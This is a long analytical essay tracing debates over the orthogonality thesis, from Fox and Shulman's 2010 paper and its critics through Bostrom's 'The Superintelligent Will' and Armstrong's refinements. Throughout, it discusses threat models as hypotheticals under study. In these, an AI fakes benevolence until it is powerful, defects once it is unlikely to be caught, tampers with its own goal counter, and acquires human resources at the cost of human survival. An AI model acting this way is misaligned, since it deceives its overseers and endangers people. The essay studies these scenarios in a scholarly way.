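People often cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation or fear punishment. An AI could have the same reasons whatever its final goal was. A paperclip maximizer that needed steel from human suppliers would have a reason to pay them.

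Fox objects in the wiki entry that these reasons apply only while humans have roughly as much power as the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing a steelworks is worth 100 to the AI and that people will impose a penalty of 200 if they catch it. With a 90% chance of being caught, the AI can expect to lose 80, so it behaves. If it becomes clever enough to reduce that chance to 10%, it can expect to gain 80. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, but its greater intelligence has removed its reason to behave.

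In a discussion of *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a LessWrong reader suggested that trade might protect people even from an AI that is better than they are at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 paperclips or 100 circuit boards, while a person can make 10 paperclips or 5 boards. The AI gives up 10 paperclips for each board it makes, while the person gives up only 2. If the AI trades the person 5 paperclips for each board, both are better off, and the AI gains 25 paperclips for every hour the person works.

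Other readers replied that this assumes the AI cannot turn its trading partner into something more useful. If it could use the person's body, food and land to build another machine like itself, it would gain 1,000 paperclips an hour instead of 25. Economists can usually ignore this possibility because human traders seldom have that option. Trade with a superintelligence would protect people only if the AI had no better use for what keeps them alive. The readers also pointed out that dealing with slow human partners might use more of the AI's resources than the trade was worth.

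#### A lasting disposition

A merchant who would never cheat, even when certain of getting away with it, can win customers who would avoid an opportunist. So a selfish merchant has a reason to become honest, as long as customers can tell the difference. The honesty might then last after the reason for it had gone. According to the *Benevolence* entry, people try to show that they are truly altruistic "to the extent that they can make their true motivations evident".

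That condition is difficult to meet with an AI. If people cannot see what it wants, it can gain their trust more easily by faking the disposition than by acquiring it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper presenting the institute's case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned that unsafe AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until they became powerful. An AI that no longer needed anyone's trust would have no reason to acquire the disposition.

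This route might still work if people could reliably inspect an AI's motives while it was still weak, and refused to let it grow until it had become permanently benevolent. The AI would then have a strong reason to change. But people would have to develop the inspection method and enforce the rule, so they would not be relying on intelligence alone.

#### Valuing human welfare for its own sake

People sometimes start helping others for selfish reasons and later come to care about them. The wiki entry calls this a moral shift of the kind Immanuel Kant described. Fox thought such a shift unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI because, as Bostrom had argued in 2003, an agent that changes its final goal usually makes its present goal harder to achieve. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues illustrated this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that made him want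 to.

The argument applies to changes that an agent foresees and can prevent, and the human cases are mostly not like that. A student who volunteers at a hospital to improve a job application may grow fond of the patients without deciding to. An AI that did not fully understand itself could change similarly. Yudkowsky and colleagues allowed for this when they said that most goals should be stable "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". But a change that nobody chose could go in any direction, so expecting it to lead to benevolence requires some further reason.

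An AI might also start with human welfare as its goal. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarized a talk in which Fox called this "axiomatic" benevolence. Fox argued that an AI with a simple goal might use up things that people value. More complex goals did not solve the problem, because humanity could survive in only a very narrow set of the many possible arrangements of the universe's atoms.

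This is another counting argument, this time about outcomes. It is a fairly good reason to worry about an AI whose goal takes no account of people, since they would survive only by luck in the outcome that best meets that goal. It does not show that designers would give an AI such a goal. Fox's practical conclusion was more modest. He argued that people should not rely on benevolence to emerge by itself, and should work carefully to build it in.

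### Cannon's reply

Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, published his response on 31 October 2010. He said he completely agreed with Fox's conclusion, but he doubted several of the arguments for it.

Fox had used the way humans treat horses as an example of how little the weak can expect from the strong. Cannon replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement was evidence against this. The movement does show that powerful creatures sometimes protect weaker ones who can't reward or punish them. But its campaigners act because they care about animals, and humans were capable of sympathy before any of them joined a movement. The example is therefore weak evidence about how a machine would behave if nobody had given it that capacity.

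Cannon also asked whether a simple goal might defeat itself, since a superintelligence meant to win at chess, make money or cure cancer could hardly succeed if it destroyed the world in which those things are possible. That depends on the goal. An AI meant to cure as many cases of cancer as possible needs patients, though it might then have a reason to make people ill. An AI whose goal is a world without cancer could achieve that by killing everyone, and making paperclips does not require people. Even where the objection works, it only gives the AI a reason to keep some people alive, which is much less than benevolence.

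Cannon next objected to Fox's claim that a superintelligence would not learn to adjust its goal. Animals and ordinary computer programs already have competing goals and change their behavior with the circumstances, so he wondered whether an inflexible mind would count as superintelligent. But a paperclip maximizer can be extremely flexible about how it makes paperclips, so a fixed final goal does not make it stupid. Cannon was right that an AI could have several competing goals. The Gandhi argument is weaker for such an AI, because one goal may gain influence at the expense of another, but Cannon still needed to explain why the benevolent goals would prevail.

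Cannon suggested that evolutionary pressures had made humans more benevolent and might do the same to other minds. He doubted that a superintelligence too rigid to respond to those pressures could last, or that humanity would survive long enough to create its successors without becoming kinder. On this view, non-benevolent superintelligences might be possible but would not persist, which is compatible with the claim that such minds can exist. These pressures presumably work through others who can reward cooperation and punish its absence, so the balance of power matters here as well. Several superintelligences might have good reasons to cooperate with one another but no reason to include humans.

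### Where the institute claimed more

The title of Fox and Shulman's paper claims only that superintelligence does not guarantee benevolence. The institute's staff and fellows made stronger claims in other texts, though they were often careful to limit them.

At the start of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether the arrival of superintelligence would go well or badly. They added that if the outcome were already fixed, there would be no point in trying to change it.

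They also wrote that "many AIs will converge" toward maximizing some goal. For example, they argued that AIs that develop under evolutionary pressure would come to value their own reproduction and prefer to spend resources on that rather than on people. If AIs found better uses for the available energy than supporting human life, human survival would become "unlikely". They concluded that a "broad range" of designs might look safe at first but cause human extinction after a rapid increase in intelligence.

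These statements are consistent with the disclaimer. A doctor can say that an untreated disease is usually fatal without predicting that the patient will die, because the patient may get treatment. The paper likewise warned about what could happen without precautions, and it proposed research on AI with reliably benevolent motives. But it also said that bad superintelligences could come from many designs, and it described a process that could produce them. It therefore made a version of the buildability claim, which goes well beyond saying that one bad superintelligence is possible. The paper did not estimate what share of the AIs people would actually build would have one of these designs.

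In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked at the institute, first made the weak claim and then a stronger one. They thought the word "intelligence" misled people, who associate it with being careful, reliable and honest, partly because people judge things by whether they feel good or bad about them. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than humans, citing the fact that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this pattern might depend on human brains and societies, which are a poor guide to machines.

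They therefore replaced "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in many different environments. They wrote that such a machine "will not necessarily be modest or honest", which is hard to dispute given their definition. The new name prevents a misunderstanding, but it does not prove that a machine could combine this ability with any particular goal.

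They supported the stronger claim with a story about a "Golem Genie", an unstoppably powerful being that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as stated. If the theory says that only pleasure matters, the genie might fill space with tiny minds that each repeat a single very pleasant experience. If told to minimize suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They thought a superoptimizer with such a goal would "likely" have unintended consequences.

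That claim about likelihood rests on how hard it is to say what people want. It does not follow from the fact that intelligence and goals can vary separately. If human values could be written down in a sentence, a machine could still be intelligent without being benevolent, but programmers could avoid the problem by typing that sentence. The genie also takes its instructions literally and applies them without limit, so the story best fits an AI with a moral theory written into it. Yudkowsky and colleagues had already suggested in 2010 that an AI might learn human values by observing people and asking them questions. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves recommended, as a promising approach, theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

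### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel published his essay on 29 October 2010, two days before Cannon's reply. He attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", which he said went "way beyond the mere statement that there are risks" in advanced AI. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but he complained that he had found no clear logical argument for the idea, and he thought anyone who wanted one would have to construct it.

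So Goertzel constructed an argument himself. It starts with somebody building an advanced, general AI without a "provably Friendly" design, meaning one whose makers can prove it will be benevolent. Such an AI will probably undergo a hard takeoff, becoming far more intelligent than people in a very short time. It will then probably be one of the "vast majority" of possible minds whose values do not fit human values well enough to keep people happy and alive. Goertzel said that this made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

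Because the argument uses "probably" twice, its conclusion can be slightly less likely than not even when each step is likely. If each step has a probability of 70%, the chance that both happen is 49%. The second step also treats the AI as a random draw from the space of possible minds, so that whatever is true of most minds is probably true of this one. Yudkowsky's count does not justify that step, and his 2006 chapter had told people to choose a particular mind deliberately, not at random.

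Goertzel's reconstruction is evidence that at least one well-informed reader understood the institute to be making a claim about likelihood. It is weaker evidence that the institute had made this particular claim, since he said he had to assemble the argument. The texts by Yudkowsky and his colleagues from 2006 to 2010 contain conditional warnings but not Goertzel's chain of probabilities, and the 2010 paper explicitly makes no prediction about the outcome. Even so, Goertzel had good reason to think they were claiming more than that intelligence does not imply benevolence. They wrote that AIs "will converge" on maximizing a goal and that human survival could become "unlikely", which are claims about what would happen as well as what is possible.

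Readers were also dissatisfied that the institute had not published a full argument. On 1 November, a LessWrong post was titled *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). In the discussion of Goertzel's essay, one comment called it an "obvious truth" that mind design space contains "every combination of intelligence and empathy". Another participant found this neither obvious nor true, and argued that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because an agent without it would miss too many chances to cooperate. This disagreement was about the existence claim, whereas Goertzel had mainly objected to the forecast.

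The weak claim could also seem too weak to justify worry. In Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan responded to a summary of the case for treating unfriendly AI as a critical problem. The summary included the claims that AI is "not automatically nice" and "by default does things we regard as harmful". Caplan called the first a "flimsy reason to worry", arguing that no creature or species, including humanity, is automatically nice.

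## What did Bostrom claim in 2012, and how did he support it?

In 2003 Bostrom called a paperclip maximizer "perfectly possible" without arguing for it. He gave an argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, a fifteen-page paper published in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. In the abstract he describes himself as "briefly arguing" for two theses. Orthogonality gets little more than two pages in the version on his website. Most of the paper concerns the other thesis, instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

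### A warning about human motives

Bostrom began with the space of all possible minds, which Yudkowsky had drawn as a sphere with humans as a tiny dot. He compared the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains had the same layers and types of neuron. Bostrom argued that people see a vast difference because they are used to comparing humans only with other humans. He did not try to count the possible minds, so he avoided the problems with Yudkowsky's count.

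People also judge machines by human standards. They say a vending machine is thinking about their hot chocolate, or a car did not want to start. Bostrom took another example from Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had presumably not considered why a giant insect with a completely different evolutionary history would find a human woman attractive.

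Bostrom thought that an AI could be even less like a human than an alien that had evolved. Such an alien would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring, and a social species might care about reputation, but an AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom wrote that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

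People can easily conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Mathematicians spent about two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one. Bostrom's warning removes a bad reason for expecting AIs to have human motives, but he still needed a reason to think that a brilliant AI whose goal is to count sand could exist.

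### Why a search for good plans can serve any goal

Bostrom gave his reason in one sentence, writing that an intelligent search for the best plans can operate "in the service of any goal". He concluded that each point on his graph of intelligence and final goals stands for a logically possible agent, apart from a few weak constraints. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. He then stated the orthogonality thesis.

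Bostrom's argument has two premises. The first defines intelligence, roughly, as the ability to find good means to an end. The second, a claim about how planning works, is that a search for good means can work in the same way whatever the end is. The planner that can count either paperclips or lives is a modest example of this. If both premises are true, high intelligence could go with nearly any final goal.

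The definition is not enough without that second premise. Temperature and solidity are defined separately, but ice cannot exist at 50°C under normal air pressure. Similarly, someone could accept Bostrom's definition of intelligence and still think that no agent can plan at a superhuman level without acquiring decent motives. A good reason to doubt that view is that a search procedure works with whatever scoring rule it has.

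However, the search needs a goal that it can score. When Armstrong asked LessWrong readers for arguments about the thesis in a post titled *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, one reader raised a problem of this kind. He argued that practical AIs have goals that refer to their own internal picture of the world, so an AI could meet its goal by changing that picture. He added that it might also put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and announce that it had made infinitely many.

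Another reader replied that an AI can use its picture of the world to predict what its actions will cause. Suppose an AI predicts that building a factory will produce 900 paperclips, while tampering with its paperclip counter will produce none but make the counter show a billion. An AI that scores plans by the number of paperclips it predicts will build the factory, while one that scores them by the number it expects the counter to show will tamper with the counter. Both AIs can be equally good at planning, but they have different goals. The objection therefore suggests that it is hard to give an AI a goal about the outside world, which Bostrom could accept. The reader who defended the paperclip maximizer admitted that nobody yet understood exactly how such an AI should sense the world and modify itself.

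The words "in principle" also mean that some discoveries could not refute the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that scientists might one day find a causal property of intelligence that perfectly predicts some property of motivation. A guess at the exact form of the law of gravity would also have looked wildly improbable before anyone discovered it. Agents that broke such a law of motivation would still be logically possible, and Bostrom claimed only logical possibility. But his claim would then be much less useful to anyone who wanted to know what a real superintelligence might do.

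### Hume's view and three ways to do without it

Bostrom next considers an objection from moral philosophy. Any sufficiently intelligent agent might come to hold moral beliefs, such as that killing people for their atoms is wrong, and it might be impossible to hold beliefs like this without being motivated by them. If both are true, a superintelligence would want to spare people, whatever goal its makers had given it.

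The Humean theory of motivation answers this objection. It holds that beliefs motivate only when combined with a desire, so a paperclip maximizer could believe that killing is wrong and have no desire to avoid it. Bostrom noted that this theory would support his thesis, and he cited defences of the theory by the philosophers Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu. But many philosophers reject the theory, and they would have had no reason to accept a thesis that depended on it. He therefore described three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

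One is that the agent might have another desire strong enough to override the moral motivation. A smoker can sincerely believe he ought to quit, feel some motivation to do so, and still light another cigarette. Similarly, a superintelligence might be reluctant to kill people but kill them anyway because its desire for paperclips is stronger.

But such an agent would care about two things, so it is not quite an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it counts each paperclip as one point and the destruction of a village as a loss of 50 points. It will destroy the village to make 100 extra paperclips, but not to make 10. Bostrom wrote that a strong enough desire could motivate an agent to pursue "any course of action", but his thesis is about final goals, and two agents can take the same action for different reasons. If the desire for paperclips were so strong that the reluctance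 only decided between options yielding the same number of paperclips, the agent would destroy the village almost as readily as one that cared only about paperclips.

The desire for paperclips also has to last. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Bostrom's replies to critics rely on final goals that are both overwhelming and stable, but he says only that an AI *could* have such goals. If understanding morality gave the agent a competing motive and also gradually weakened its desire for paperclips, the moral motive might eventually outweigh that desire. Anyone who expects the desire to weaken needs to explain why, because people often keep desires they disapprove of.

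Second, Bostrom suggested that an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs at all. An anthropologist can predict which foods a community will refuse as unclean without believing that any food is unclean. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer would need to know which actions people consider wrong, since people might try to stop it, but it would not obviously need moral beliefs of its own.

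A moral realist could reply that a mind far better than humans at practically every kind of inquiry would discover moral truths along with all the others. Bostrom had allowed for this in 2003. But an agent that could discover moral truths may never look for them. Later in the 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that agents have no general reason to seek knowledge that is useless to them, and that they usually have a reason to protect their final goals from change. So a paperclip maximizer that suspected moral inquiry would change its goal would have a reason to avoid it. It might still come across a moral truth by accident while studying people, but the thesis requires only that some possible agent with the same goal and intelligence never does. This seems to be the best of his three suggestions.

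Bostrom also suggested that a mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. He borrowed Yudkowsky's term "optimization process" as a neutral name for such a system, which would have no beliefs to motivate it. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) makes a related point. Even if all rational agents with conscious goals and plans came to share the same values, a machine without conscious goals might not, and it could still be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings.

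It is unclear whether this is a real alternative. Natural selection produces intricate results without beliefs, but it has no foresight, so it is not an example of superhuman planning. A machine that plans must contain something that represents steel, factories and the police, and many philosophers would call those representations beliefs. Bostrom also made his suggestion conditional on somebody being able to construct such a system to pursue "any given final goal", which is very close to the thesis he was defending.

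Bostrom needs only one of the three suggestions to be right, so an objector has to rule out all of them. This defends the thesis well but gives little positive support for it. Armstrong saw the paper the same way. He told LessWrong readers that the journal had accepted a paper in which Bostrom pointed out that the thesis is "compatible with" many philosophical positions that seem to contradict it. He hoped to write a second paper with the positive arguments. In the draft, he wrote that Bostrom had argued that the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory, and he promised to "directly present arguments in its favour".

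### Why Bostrom wrote "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Some philosophers call certain desires irrational in themselves, such as the longing to count blades of grass. Bostrom quoted another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. If he has to choose on a Monday between agony on Tuesday and mild pain on Wednesday, he chooses the agony. He does not expect it to hurt any less, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

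Parfit argued that this man's preference is irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because he needed to claim only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could skillfully compare surgeons, check their records and arrange an agonizing operation for Tuesday. Bostrom thought the man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality", meaning that he is excellent at getting what he wants, even if he lacked some of a fully rational person's sensitivity to reasons.

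"Impeccable" may be too generous a description of the man's reasoning. On Monday he might pay $10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. Once the surgeon started on Tuesday, he would gladly pay another $10 to stop and go back to Wednesday. He would then have spent $20 to get the appointment he already had, and some philosophers would count this as bad planning as well as a strange preference. But this happens because what he cares about changes with the day of the week. A paperclip maximizer has the same goal every day, so it would not waste its resources in this way.

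Bostrom similarly argued that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and even if nobody can fully understand them without being motivated to act on them. These assumptions combine moral realism with a form of moral internalism that applies to every possible mind, which seems to be the worst case for the thesis. He reasoned that an agent might be an excellent planner but lack some ability needed for full rationality or for fully understanding the moral facts.

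A machine might predict every moral judgement people make without understanding morality in the way that would motivate it, just as someone who can't taste could learn enough chemistry to predict which wines competition judges will prefer. An opponent could argue that whatever lets a mind plan brilliantly also lets it understand morality fully. Bostrom did not disprove this, but the opponent needs more than a definition of "full understanding" to support it. If full understanding of a moral fact is defined to include being motivated by it, then a superintelligence that isn't motivated lacks full understanding by definition, but it could be just as dangerous.

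About half of Bostrom's discussion of the thesis explains what he means by intelligence. A wider definition could make the thesis false, but the same machines could still exist, and people would need another word for their abilities. He used a narrower definition because he wanted to predict what different systems would do. Whether a system's behavior counts as rational or moral can matter, but he did not want that question to distract people from the possibility of a very powerful system that was neither.

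A reader who replied to Armstrong's post described several conversations in which he asked people to imagine a machine that always picks the action that leads to the most paperclips. They would answer that such a machine was not truly intelligent. He then told them that the definition did not matter, because humanity might one day build the machine anyway. They agreed that it would be dangerous because it was "super-efficient", which was what he had meant by superintelligent. His reply settled the argument about the word, but he still assumed that somebody could build a machine that efficient with that goal.

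### Predicting an agent with strange goals

Bostrom argued that people could still predict some of what a superintelligence would do, even if it could want almost anything. If designers manage to give an AI a stable goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. An AI made by copying a human brain may keep some of that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

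*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, contains a good example of the first kind of prediction. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, because that would have required playing chess as well as it did. But they could be confident that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that engineers working on a more general AI would similarly have to check what the system was trying to do, because they could not check its behavior in every situation.

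Instrumental convergence allows some predictions about an AI even when nobody knows its final goal. Bostrom gave the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could finish the job quickly and then use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking if this didn't hinder its goal and nothing else would serve the goal better. Almost any goal could therefore give a powerful agent a reason to acquire resources that people need.

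In his conclusions, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi is no less possible than one that cares about human welfare, and "probably technically easier" to build. His argument about planning is only that a search can serve either goal, so it supports the claim about possibility but not the one about ease. The second claim is still plausible, because a programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to define human welfare. Paperclips and grains of sand are somewhere in between, since an AI would need some way to recognize physical objects.

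### What Bostrom took from others

In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the philosopher David Chalmers had already discussed whether a superintelligence's values would depend on its intelligence. Most of what he wrote about giving AIs good values assumed that intelligence and values are independent. He attributed this view to Hume and contrasted it with Immanuel Kant's view that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, a superintelligence might reject its makers' values as irrational. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary posted on LessWrong in early 2011, explains that people would then have less control over the machine's values, but that a more rational machine would have better values.

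Chalmers had more sympathy with Hume's view but was not certain of it. He also drew a distinction that Bostrom later used, writing that intelligence and rationality might be separable, or that Kant might have had in mind a special kind of rationality with morality already built into it. Bostrom went further and argued that the thesis could hold even if Kant was right about rationality. Chalmers accepted that some systems, at least limited ones, could keep their values separate from their reasoning, but he doubted whether all AIs would be like that and whether it was an effective way to build one. Bostrom did not answer these doubts, and he cited Chalmers's article only in a footnote about instrumental goals.

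Bostrom drew openly on the Singularity Institute's work. He quoted Yudkowsky's chapter and, on the problem of giving a superintelligence a chosen goal, referred readers to a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky on complex values and one by Daniel Dewey on how an AI could learn what to value. He cited manuscripts by Carl Shulman and Peter de Blanc that the institute had published or hosted. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, for comments, along with Armstrong and several others. But the works he cited on Hume, Parfit and moral motivation were all by academic philosophers. The institute's writers contributed more to his warning about human motives and to the practical problem of choosing an AI's goals.

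Bostrom did not cite *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, which Fox and Shulman had presented in 2010 and which discusses some of the same ideas. They had considered whether an AI might acquire a lasting disposition to treat people well because this would win their trust. Bostrom similarly wrote that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. He cited another of Shulman's manuscripts there. He also warned that an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperated with people only because this served that goal, would turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. This resembles Fox and Shulman's doubts about good behavior that depends on rewards.

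These similarities do not prove that Bostrom had read their paper. He had been writing about stable goals since 2003, and he could have found the point about trust in Shulman's other work. But people close to him knew the paper. Muehlhauser and Helm cited it at the start of their own 2012 paper, next to Chalmers's article.

Bostrom seems to have coined the name "orthogonality thesis". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* credits his paper with introducing it. Armstrong, in the draft of his own paper, dated Bostrom's statement of the thesis to 2011, so a version was probably circulating before the journal published Bostrom's paper. The published version of Armstrong's paper says that Bostrom had "formalised" the thesis, which suggests that Armstrong thought the idea itself was older.

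People at the institute were discussing the paper before the journal's May issue. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which records an exchange on 11 and 12 April, Muehlhauser said he preferred Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence to earlier ones and asked Goertzel which parts of it failed to persuade him. Goertzel began with the orthogonality thesis.

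The two groups also wrote together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook lists Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper about controlling an AI that only answers questions, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) thanked Yudkowsky and Shulman for their help and cited a LessWrong wiki page on the paperclip maximizer, naming Yudkowsky as its author. But Bostrom used the paperclip example in *The Superintelligent Will* without crediting anyone.

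## Which exceptions and limits were written into the thesis?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, just before stating the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom listed three exceptions to the idea that every level of intelligence can go with every final goal. He called them "weak constraints". Armstrong ruled out further goals in 2013, and Yudkowsky later set different limits. A discovery that refutes one version of the thesis may therefore not refute another.

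### Small minds, unused goals and the wish to be stupid

Bostrom wrote that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because it would not have enough memory for them. Suppose a machine has 20 bits of memory for its goal. It can store one of at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, different goals. If a goal is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, this is enough for every ranking of nine outcomes (362,880) but not for every ranking of ten (3,628,800).

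This exception removes the corner of Bostrom's graph that combines low intelligence with complicated goals. It does not affect the paperclip maximizer, since a superintelligence would have far more memory than it needs for such a simple goal.

Bostrom added that an agent may not have a goal unless the goal is part of how it makes decisions. Someone could save an essay about justice on a chess computer, but the computer would not have justice as a goal if it never used the essay to choose a move. To have that goal, it would need to predict how its actions affect justice and act on the predictions. That takes processing power and perhaps intelligence, so extra memory alone will not give a simple machine a complicated goal.

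His last exception applies to minds that can modify themselves. A brilliant mind with an urgent desire to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for very long". Such a mind could still exist, so the exception limits how long the combination lasts. The desire has to be urgent because an agent that wants to be stupid in a thousand years has a reason to stay intelligent until then, to make sure it happens.

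*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a post on Lincoln Cannon's website, disputes the word "weak". It argues that an agent cannot have the countless goals that its memory and processing capacity are too limited to comprehend, and that logic and physics prevent countless self-undermining goals from lasting. On this view, these exceptions defeat Bostrom's main point.

Arithmetic supports part of this objection. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, so if each describes a different goal, the machine with 20 bits can distinguish only about one in a million of them. Any finite mind can likewise distinguish only a tiny fraction of possible goals, because a goal's description can be arbitrarily long. If "more or less any final goal" meant most goals by number, the thesis would be false for every finite mind.

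But Bostrom's main concern was whether high intelligence rules out strange goals, and more memory lets a mind have a wider range of goals. The objection about self-undermining goals is more relevant because it could apply to a superintelligence, but the goal of making paperclips does not obviously undermine itself. Cannon ends the post by accepting a milder claim, that final goals can vary among possible minds much more than people would guess from knowing humans and animals.

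### "More or less" and "in principle"

The phrase "more or less" appears twice in the thesis, once before "any level of intelligence" and once before "any final goal". *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* explains it as a reference to the three exceptions. But the first use could also exempt the very highest levels of intelligence. The thesis would then be compatible with the view Bostrom wanted to challenge, that all the greatest minds become benevolent.

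Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noticed this possible reading in a comment on Yudkowsky's reference page about the thesis. He concluded from Bostrom's other writing that Bostrom meant to exempt only low levels of intelligence. The 2012 paper supports his conclusion, because Bostrom wrote there that artificial minds can have utterly inhuman goals, and that this holds "even (indeed especially)" for extremely intelligent ones.

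Bostrom stated the thesis more carefully in some places than in others. His abstract mentions "some caveats" but omits "in principle". The formal statement has two sentences. In the first, intelligence and final goals are axes "along which possible agents can freely vary", with no "more or less". The second begins "In other words" and adds "in principle" and "more or less", but it does not quite restate the first. Free variation suggests that an agent could become more intelligent while its goal stayed the same, whereas the second sentence only requires each combination to be possible.

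Bostrom explained in the paper's fourth footnote what kind of possibility he meant. The thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but not that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". Logical possibility requires only that a description contain no contradiction. A solid ball of highly enriched uranium a kilometre wide is logically possible, for example, even though it would blow itself apart long before anyone could finish building it.

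The footnote therefore gives no reason to expect either a paperclip maximizer or a kind superintelligence. But in the same paper, before stating the thesis, Bostrom wrote that "it would be easier" to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. He was slightly more cautious in the conclusions, where he included the word "probably" in his remark about the digits of pi.

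These remarks do not contradict the footnote, since one mountain can be easier to climb than another even if both are very hard.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* goes further, claiming that in the first remark Bostrom asserted "a fairly strong relationship" between intelligence and goals. That does not follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of AIs at every level of intelligence have simple goals. Most AIs would then have simple goals, but knowing an AI's intelligence would not help anyone guess its goals. There would be a relationship only if simple goals became more or less common as intelligence increased. The post is right, however, that the remark is about more than logical possibility.

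### Armstrong's excluded goals

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself.

Armstrong's agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent and sufficiently powerful set of mechanical rules for proving things about arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and he showed how to construct such a statement. A mind that proves things by rules of this kind therefore has a Gödel statement that it cannot prove. A more intelligent version of the mind might be able to prove it. But if Armstrong's agent becomes more intelligent, it will want to prove the Gödel statement of a version more intelligent still. So nobody can raise the agent's intelligence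 without changing what it is trying to prove.

Armstrong allowed agents to have logically impossible goals, even though they could never achieve them. His example was disproving modus ponens within classical logic. Modus ponens is the rule by which people conclude that the street is wet from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining". Armstrong called disproving it "a perfectly fine goal". The agent would soon realize that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

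His other counterexamples were an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. Like Bostrom, he thought an agent with the first goal would not stay intelligent for long. He added that it was hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place.

Armstrong therefore excluded all final goals that "intrinsically refer to the intelligence level of the agent". The rule excludes even the goal of being as intelligent as possible for its own sake, although an agent with that goal would have no trouble staying intelligent. It does not exclude a paperclip maximizer that wants more intelligence in order to make more paperclips, because gaining intelligence is only an instrumental goal for that agent.

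The rule is less clear for goals that depend on other people's wishes. An AI that wants only to please its owner has a goal that does not mention intelligence. But if the owner decides a stupider machine would be safer, the AI will have a reason to become stupider.

Armstrong also excluded goals that are too complex to use. If describing an agent's goal takes five planets' worth of material, or the agent needs twenty years each time it checks its goal, it cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. This limit applies even to a superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's exception for complex goals applied to very unintelligent systems. Armstrong did not say exactly where the limit lies, only that a goal must be of "feasible complexity".

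### From free variation to existence

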